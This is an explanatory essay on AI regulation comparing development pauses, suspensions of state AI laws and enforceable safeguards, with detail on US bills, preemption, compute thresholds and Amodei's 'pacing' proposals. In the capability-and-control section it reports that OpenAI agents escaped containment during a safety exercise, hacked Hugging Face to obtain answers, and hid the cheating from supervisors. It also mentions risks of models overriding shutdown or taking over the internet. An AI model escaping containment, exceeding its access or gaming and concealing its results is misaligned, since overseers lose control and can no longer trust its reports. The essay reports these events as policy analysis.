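# Moratoria versus safeguards in the regulation of artificial intelligence

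## Two kinds of moratorium and what a safeguard is

A moratorium is a temporary halt that an authority orders or several parties agree to keep. In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, people use the word for two opposite demands. The first is to halt AI development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would stop work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The second is to halt the laws that govern AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a clause that would have barred US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). A third group wants neither halt and asks for protections that consumers and citizens can enforce.

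Both kinds of moratorium are also called a "pause", so a headline about a "federal AI pause" doesn't make clear what would stop. An open letter of 2023 asked AI laboratories to "pause" the training of their strongest systems for six months and, failing that, asked governments to "institute a moratorium". The sponsors of a later bill against new data centres quote the letter in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). In 2025 the backers of the halt on state laws rebranded it a "temporary pause", according to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), and the American Innovators Network used the same word in the title of *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*.

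### Pause, suspension and safeguard

A pause is a temporary moratorium on developing, training or building AI. It may work indirectly, for instance through a ban on new data centres, where companies train and run their systems. A pause differs from a permanent ban, but one bill can contain both. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, proposes a lasting ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains) and a pause on other advanced systems until a regulator has its rules in place. Other proposals tie the end of a prohibition to scientific and public opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

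A suspension is a moratorium on AI laws, in which legislators or officials block the laws, delay them or decline to enforce them. S&P Global (2025) reported that in late 2025 President Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported suspending state and local AI rules. Suspensions can also apply to federal rules. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow the suspension of federal regulations that AI companies identify as obstacles, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank.

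A suspension can leave in force laws that apply to everyone. Under the 2025 clause, a state could still have used its consumer protection law against a company that deceived people with AI, so long as the law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a guide by two supporters, Frazier and Thierer, presents this exception as crucial.

A safeguard is an enforceable duty on those who make or use AI, or a right of those whom AI affects, and it applies while AI stays in use. A company's promise does not qualify. The major developers were already publishing frameworks for managing severe risks when California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and imposes civil penalties if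 they do not. Supporters of safeguards often oppose suspending state AI laws. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Reject Effort To Block States from Regulating AI* argues that a block on state laws would weaken consumer protection while no adequate federal framework exists.

| | Pause | Suspension | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is halted | The training or building of advanced AI | AI laws, or the start of the duties in them | Nothing |
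| Who asks for it | Sanders, Casar and some employees of AI companies | Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce | The Center for American Progress and state legislators who write AI laws |
| What ends the halt | Safety rules, or a scientific consensus with public support | A fixed date, or an earlier act of the legislature | There is no halt; the duty lasts until lawmakers repeal it |
| Who bears the risk meanwhile | People who would have gained from AI that now comes later, and the companies that wait | People whom AI harms in ways that general law does not cover | Companies, which pay to comply, and anyone hurt through a gap in the rules or in their enforcement |

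### States, Congress and preemption

US states hold what courts call the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and can use only the powers the Constitution grants it, such as its power over commerce between states. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, offers the rule of thumb that the states have the best claim to purely local matters of health and safety, and the federal government to interstate commerce and national security. AI can involve both. A Denver landlord's rejection of a tenant based on a software recommendation seems a local matter, but customers in all fifty states may use the model inside that software.

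Where federal and state law conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. Lawyers call this preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out its forms. Express preemption rests on explicit words in a federal statute or regulation. Without such words, a court can infer implied preemption because federal rules already fill the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Judges have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' police power unless it makes that intent clear, but the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently.

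Federal preemption can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt water quality standards that are stricter than the federal ones but not weaker. Duke University (2022) explains that a statute creates a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws. Federal law on medical devices sets a ceiling, barring any state requirement that differs from the federal one.

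Whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling can matter more than its content. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If Congress set a 30-day limit as a floor, California's 15-day limit would still apply, but a 30-day ceiling would give every developer 30 days.

A suspension of state laws by Congress is temporary preemption, and which laws it covers depends on the drafting. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, uses "moratorium" for a bar on new state laws and "preemption" for the invalidation of both existing and new ones. The 2025 House text covered existing laws as well as new ones. It barred enforcement of any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted in Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now*. The American Innovators Network, by contrast, described the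 federal pause it supported as a freeze on laws that had not yet taken effect.

When Congress removes state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins, in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), found this pattern across a century of new technologies, and they read the Supreme Court as requiring some federal scheme. Riggs disagrees. He accepts that Congress may not command state legislatures, as the Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA*, but argues that it may give private parties a right to be free of a certain kind of state law without creating federal rules to go with it. This disagreement matters much more for a plan that only suspends state laws than for one that also replaces them. In March 2026 the White House asked for replacement, urging Congress to adopt uniform federal rules for AI. The request did not itself change any law (Morgan Lewis, *White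 House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

### Rules before harm, liability after it

Rules that apply beforehand require a company to test a system, document it, warn its users or, in the strictest regimes, obtain a licence before anyone is harmed. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. US discrimination law relies mostly on liability. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that courts typically step in after discrimination has occurred, and the employer or landlord is usually held liable because a software supplier is harder to sue. Colorado departed from this approach by combining the two methods in its 2024 AI Act. As enacted, the law required developers to document their systems and assess them for bias before use in decisions about housing, jobs, health care or education, and made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care.

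Scholars call the first method "ex ante risk regulation". Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, in *Regulating AI* (2026), report the criticism that this method takes the adoption of AI for granted and may miss the harms that are hardest to quantify. Either method can supply a safeguard, as long as a regulator or an injured person can enforce it. A suspension that spares general law removes many of the rules that apply before any harm occurs, because those tend to name AI, but it leaves much of the ordinary law of liability in place.

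An EU regulation binds people in every member state directly, without a national statute. It becomes law when it enters into force, but each duty in it binds only from its date of application, which can be years later. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024 (Chee, Koh and Lee, *Global tug of war over AI rules*, 2026), and its duties apply in stages. Some fall on providers, who develop AI and market it under their own name, and others on deployers, who use it in their work (definitions from Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026). The strictest duties for products in daily use concern high-risk systems, meaning AI used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of 2026, postponed those duties. Such a delay is a suspension even though the AI Act itself stays in force.

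### Frontier models and computation thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, and developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Lawmakers have therefore turned to the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

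SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. These developers must make some disclosures, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

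*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that a run of 10²² FLOP would occupy 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same 16 chips about 190 years, or 160,000 chips about a week. A high threshold appeals to regulators partly because few companies can afford such runs, so it spares small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses this advantage.

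A threshold determines who a rule covers but not what the rule requires. California and the EU use thresholds to trigger safeguards. The draft treaty uses them to impose a pause, and would require monitoring from 10²² FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the higher threshold by mid-2025. The treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit training based on the resulting system's capabilities.

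The computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. Risk rises gradually, while a threshold splits models into two groups. Training computation also excludes the computation a model uses when people run it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons longer or tries many answers. Neither the EU rule nor a since-revoked US executive order with a 10²⁶ threshold attached any duty to the computation used after training. Regulators also depend heavily on developers' reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical way to check the figures in either regime.

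### Consumer harm and catastrophic harm

A model's size is a poor guide to everyday harms, which depend more on how people use it. A scammer can clone a voice with a small model. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, one of the bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), would prohibit computer-generated impersonation. Hiring or lending software may reject people unfairly, which was Colorado's concern. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a child or to someone in distress, and Illinois has banned the use of AI in therapy. These harms usually affect people one at a time, and a court can often set damages for them if the victim finds out what happened.

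The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher. SB 53 covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. A screening tool that wrongly rejected a hundred thousand job applicants would not meet the definition. The EU AI Act covers both sorts of harm, through high-risk duties that depend on the area of use and systemic-risk duties that depend largely on computation.

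### How the camps overlap

A person can support a halt to AI, a halt to AI laws, both, or neither. Someone may want a pause on frontier training and strong state laws on hiring software, or may oppose both halts and want only safeguards. A supporter of a pause might also want state laws suspended because they think one national authority should regulate AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would start with a pause and then impose a safeguard, requiring federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

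People's party and office are poor predictors of their answers. Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have joined in opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI Act and later endorsed a moratorium on state AI laws, as Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Bullock thinks the 2025 suspension was far too broad, but he doubts that the government should license frontier AI as it licenses drugs. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for more government oversight of their own industry, and Trump was resisting it.

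People disagree on four points. On innovation, they dispute how much useful AI would be lost to a pause or a safeguard. On competition, they dispute which companies and countries would gain. On democratic control, they dispute who may stop AI, or stop the rules for it. On consumer protection, they dispute whether existing law is enough for the people AI harms.

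## The case for pausing the development of advanced AI

Supporters of a pause argue that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the means to control them. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so court-awarded damages would come too late. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone, so some authority must halt all the leading developers together. Few critics reject every step of this argument. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that capabilities are outrunning control and that commercial rivalry makes this worse, but he opposes a halt.

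### Capability and control

Amodei and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act both point to an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that came to light in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

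The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that equally disobedient agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worries about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

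In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories conceded that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not call for a pause.

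Lawmakers move slowly compared with AI development. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to produce a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

Critics of this premise think that control can catch up while development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. In *Reacting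 to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, meaning to make its goals match what people intend. Neither side can measure how far control lags behind capability, so both argue mostly from incidents and forecasts.

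The argument also assumes that researchers could use the extra time well. Amodei thinks this was false in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or to act coherently in the world. He writes that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

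### Harms that liability reaches too late

Liability deters a company less when the potential harm exceeds everything it owns, and not at all if nobody would survive to sue. Sanders has spoken of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His office says people have already used AI to create new viruses, and warns of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions.

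Some opponents of a pause agree that liability alone is not enough. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues for regulation in addition to liability and wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives differ from the public's.

Critics of a pause object that lawmakers would be punishing people for harm that nobody has suffered yet. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline, which faults the bill for targeting existing AI over what future AI might do. Supporters can answer that waiting for proof would mean waiting for the catastrophe itself. That answer justifies acting before harm occurs, but so could mandatory tests or licences. To justify a pause, supporters must also show that no test or safeguard now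 available is good enough to let development continue.

### Why no company stops alone

*Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories' employers have said much the same. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. In February Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

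Companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay their deployment, if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of systems it could not operate safely, and Meta made a similar promise. Sanders's office complained in September 2026 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these promises. Each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and would fall behind its rivals if it stopped.

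Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too.

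Anthropic's own speed supports the pessimists. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors, so a company can stop alone for weeks. But no leading developer has stopped alone for years, which is the length of pause Lifland has in mind.

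Even someone who accepts all these premises may reject a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risks but wanted "a more measured approach".

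### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

In March 2023 over a thousand scientists and business leaders signed an open letter, among them Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (quoted in a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026). They argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

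No leading laboratory stopped, and governments did not impose the moratorium the letter proposed as a fallback. Musk went on to lead an AI company, xAI. In December 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to Sanders's office.

A six-month pause expires whether or not anyone has made AI safer. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, instead proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. Development continues as long as models pass, so the scheme depends on the quality of the tests.

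The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next round of training runs. Under the prohibition, a company could still have trained a stronger model, provided the model fell short of superintelligence. The one-sentence statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, but does not specify who would judge whether they have been met or any penalty for violating the prohibition.

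### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would supply the missing enforcement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The EU's AI Act also uses the 10²⁵ threshold, but only to trigger safeguards.

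After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before release. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

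The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls, but the US would begin its own pause without waiting for other countries. Some people in the tech industry object to this. Casar has told critics who prefer voluntary promises that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. He has also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

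According to Fortune, several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The magazine also judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Whether existing AI would fall under the ban

The sponsors' early summary of the ban covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many current general-purpose models arguably fit that description, since they can write software, translate, summarise legal documents and answer medical questions at least as well as many people. The text introduced on 23 September is narrower and, as Stan describes it, bans only systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

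Whether any existing model passes this stricter test depends on which humans it must beat. The strongest models of late 2026 would outperform a typical adult on most written tasks, but it is less clear whether they would outperform the leading specialist in each field. In July 2026 a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* described frontier laboratories as "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which implies that they had not yet reached it. In November Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The answer also depends on which domains are included, since a list made up mostly of office work would give a different result from one that included caring for a child or repairing a machine.

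The bill's alternative definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nothing suggests that an existing model can do this. But the early summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, and that phrase might cover a model able to run an effective disinformation campaign.

The part of the bill most likely to cover existing models concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display these characteristics. The OpenAI agents that hid their cheating already seem to meet the description, which supports Reason's objection that, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has traits the bill would ban.

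A more lenient reading is possible. Stan describes the capacity for self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, and the department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities would make little sense if every system that had one were already illegal. But engineers who could go to prison under the law should not have to guess which reading a court will adopt. The computation threshold for the pause is much clearer, though it measures danger more crudely. The department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing tests for each characteristic before anyone is prosecuted.

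### Amodei's alternative: pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September 2026, shortly before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

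- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares its members to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
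- **Coordination in democratic countries.** Frontier companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support, because competitors that jointly slow down may run into antitrust law.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

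Outside evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check whether it is kept. They can also begin work before any law passes. Anthropic had started working with some by November, and the White House advocated similar steps across the industry in a voluntary accord.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. This criticism applies to voluntary pacing and is much weaker against rules that a government writes and enforces.

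In part two, published on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Most of these are safeguards, but he would also let the government block a release, or even a training run inside a company, if it posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but warns that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgment calls.

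The limit on self-improvement would bar a company that had built a significantly more capable model from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost the company much.

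### What the delays buy

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. The six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic postpones one training run while the rest of its research continues.

A waiting period achieves more because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates delays to two milestones: AI that performs AI research at the level of the best humans, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by roughly three and a half to five months. That estimate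 assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found comparable results for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait delaying it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm its estimates. If the model is roughly right, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

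Pause advocates regard this as far too little. Olle Häggström compared the first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and after reading part two he changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

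| Proposal | What stops | Start | Length and exit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At once | At least six months | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as a fallback |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | At once | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None specified |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Building and deploying superintelligence | On becoming law | Permanent | Prison for individuals, the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
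| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | On becoming law | Until the new department has its staff and rules | The same penalties, then a system of charters |
| Waiting period in part two | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones | When a company has built such a model | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency may extend it | Federal law; Anthropic's 14-day version is voluntary |
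| Lifland's plan | AI research and development | As soon as possible | Until an international deal takes over or negotiations fail | National governments, then an agreement between them |

### Stored computing power

Some critics fear that a pause would make later advances in AI more sudden. Chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so developers could make rapid progress once the pause ended.

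Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and a pause lasts two years. When the pause ends, the company can train a model with four times as much computation as before. Without a pause, it would have had the same computing power on that date, but it would first have built a model of intermediate size. In this example, the pause removes a chance for researchers and regulators to learn from a weaker model, though it does not make the most powerful model arrive sooner. The objection is therefore to the assumption that a pause gives efforts to control AI time to catch up, and it matters most to those who, like Amodei, think that safety researchers learn mainly by studying capable models.

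Supporters have two replies. First, a regulator can lift the pause gradually, and the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would let the department approve larger training runs in stages. Second, lawmakers can halt more of the research and construction that would otherwise continue during a pause. Lifland's pause covers all research and development, and others would stop the construction of data centres. Each addition makes the later jump smaller but the pause more burdensome. The Sanders–Casar bill does not restrict work below 10²⁵ operations, so companies could keep refining their methods on smaller models throughout the pause.

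### Verification

One objection to answering competitive pressure with a coordinated pause is that a pause nobody can verify rewards whoever cheats. *Pacing the Frontier* concedes that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately. One of the employees behind it commented that pacing would work only internationally, and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

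Large training runs are difficult to hide. At the chip speed that the draft treaty on superintelligence assumes, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week, or 1,600 chips for ten weeks. Inspectors could plausibly find the larger site from its purchases and electricity use. The smaller site would be easier to conceal, and a developer could spread the work over an even longer period. Better training methods would also let a company build the same capability with less computation, below the threshold.

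Embedded evaluators can see what a company is doing with its computers, including work that no computation threshold would catch, without relying on the company's reports. That independence is valuable because OpenAI itself overlooked its agents' misconduct for nearly two weeks. But evaluators cannot inspect a laboratory that refuses to admit them or that they do not know exists. A government enforcing a domestic pause could use legal powers and the threat of prison to overcome refusals. Inspectors working abroad would need the host government's consent. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is a more modest goal than a worldwide halt and perhaps a necessary step towards one.

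### Ending a temporary halt

Critics also doubt that a temporary halt would end. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date and lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Congress could prolong it by withholding money, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and a lawsuit against the rules might also prolong it. The 2025 statement is even more open-ended, because a few prominent dissenters could always claim that scientific consensus was lacking.

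Supporters reply that a fixed end date would not address the danger, which depends on what AI can do and how well people can control it. Neither changes just because six months have passed. Supporters can add that the Sanders–Casar condition is an administrative task that a willing government could finish. But staffing a department and writing rules would not show that anyone had learned to control advanced AI. The pause could therefore end with the technical problem unsolved, and safety would then depend on how strictly the department granted charters.

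Lawmakers could give the pause both an end date and conditions for lifting it. It might expire after two years unless Congress voted to renew it, and the department would have to publish in advance the tests a developer must pass. Supporters would risk losing the renewal vote just when the danger was greatest. But opponents would know when they could next challenge the pause, and companies would know what they had to demonstrate to resume work.

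## The case for halting new AI data centres

Some people who want to slow AI, or to avoid paying for it, oppose the data centres where companies train and run it. A data centre is easy to see, and it needs land, water, a power connection and usually a local permit, which a town council can refuse even though it can't inspect a training run. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, has stopped accepting rezoning and building applications for data centres until the end of June 2027.

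Advocates give two reasons for a halt. The first is the harm to households and neighbours, mainly higher electricity bills, heavy water use, lost land, noise and dirty air. The second is leverage over AI itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their federal bill in March 2026, Sanders's office said the bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal AI law for surveillance and sexual deepfakes as well as for electricity bills.

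A halt meant to protect neighbours can end once developers cover their own costs and control their pollution, but one meant to pressure Congress into regulating AI has to last until Congress does so, even if new data centres cost nobody else anything.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The House version, H.R. 9442, followed on 24 June, with Jim McGovern and Rashida Tlaib among its cosponsors. By August, neither bill had left committee.

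From the day it became law, the bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". Finished data centres could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal.

The bill covers a site of any size if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if the site has either liquid cooling for its hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. News reports usually give 20 megawatts as the bill's size limit, but that figure applies only to this second test. Liquid cooling and high-powered racks are typical of AI computing,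 so the second test would cover a large site equipped for AI whatever its owner said it was for. Connected sites under common control count as one, which stops a developer from avoiding the limit by splitting a project into several small ones.

The halt would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure three things:

- **Approval before release.** The federal government reviews AI products and approves them as safe and effective before companies release them.
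- **Shared gains.** Workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- **Conditions on later data centres.** New or upgraded sites don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities can approve or reject them, they receive no government subsidy, and they create union jobs with strong labour standards.

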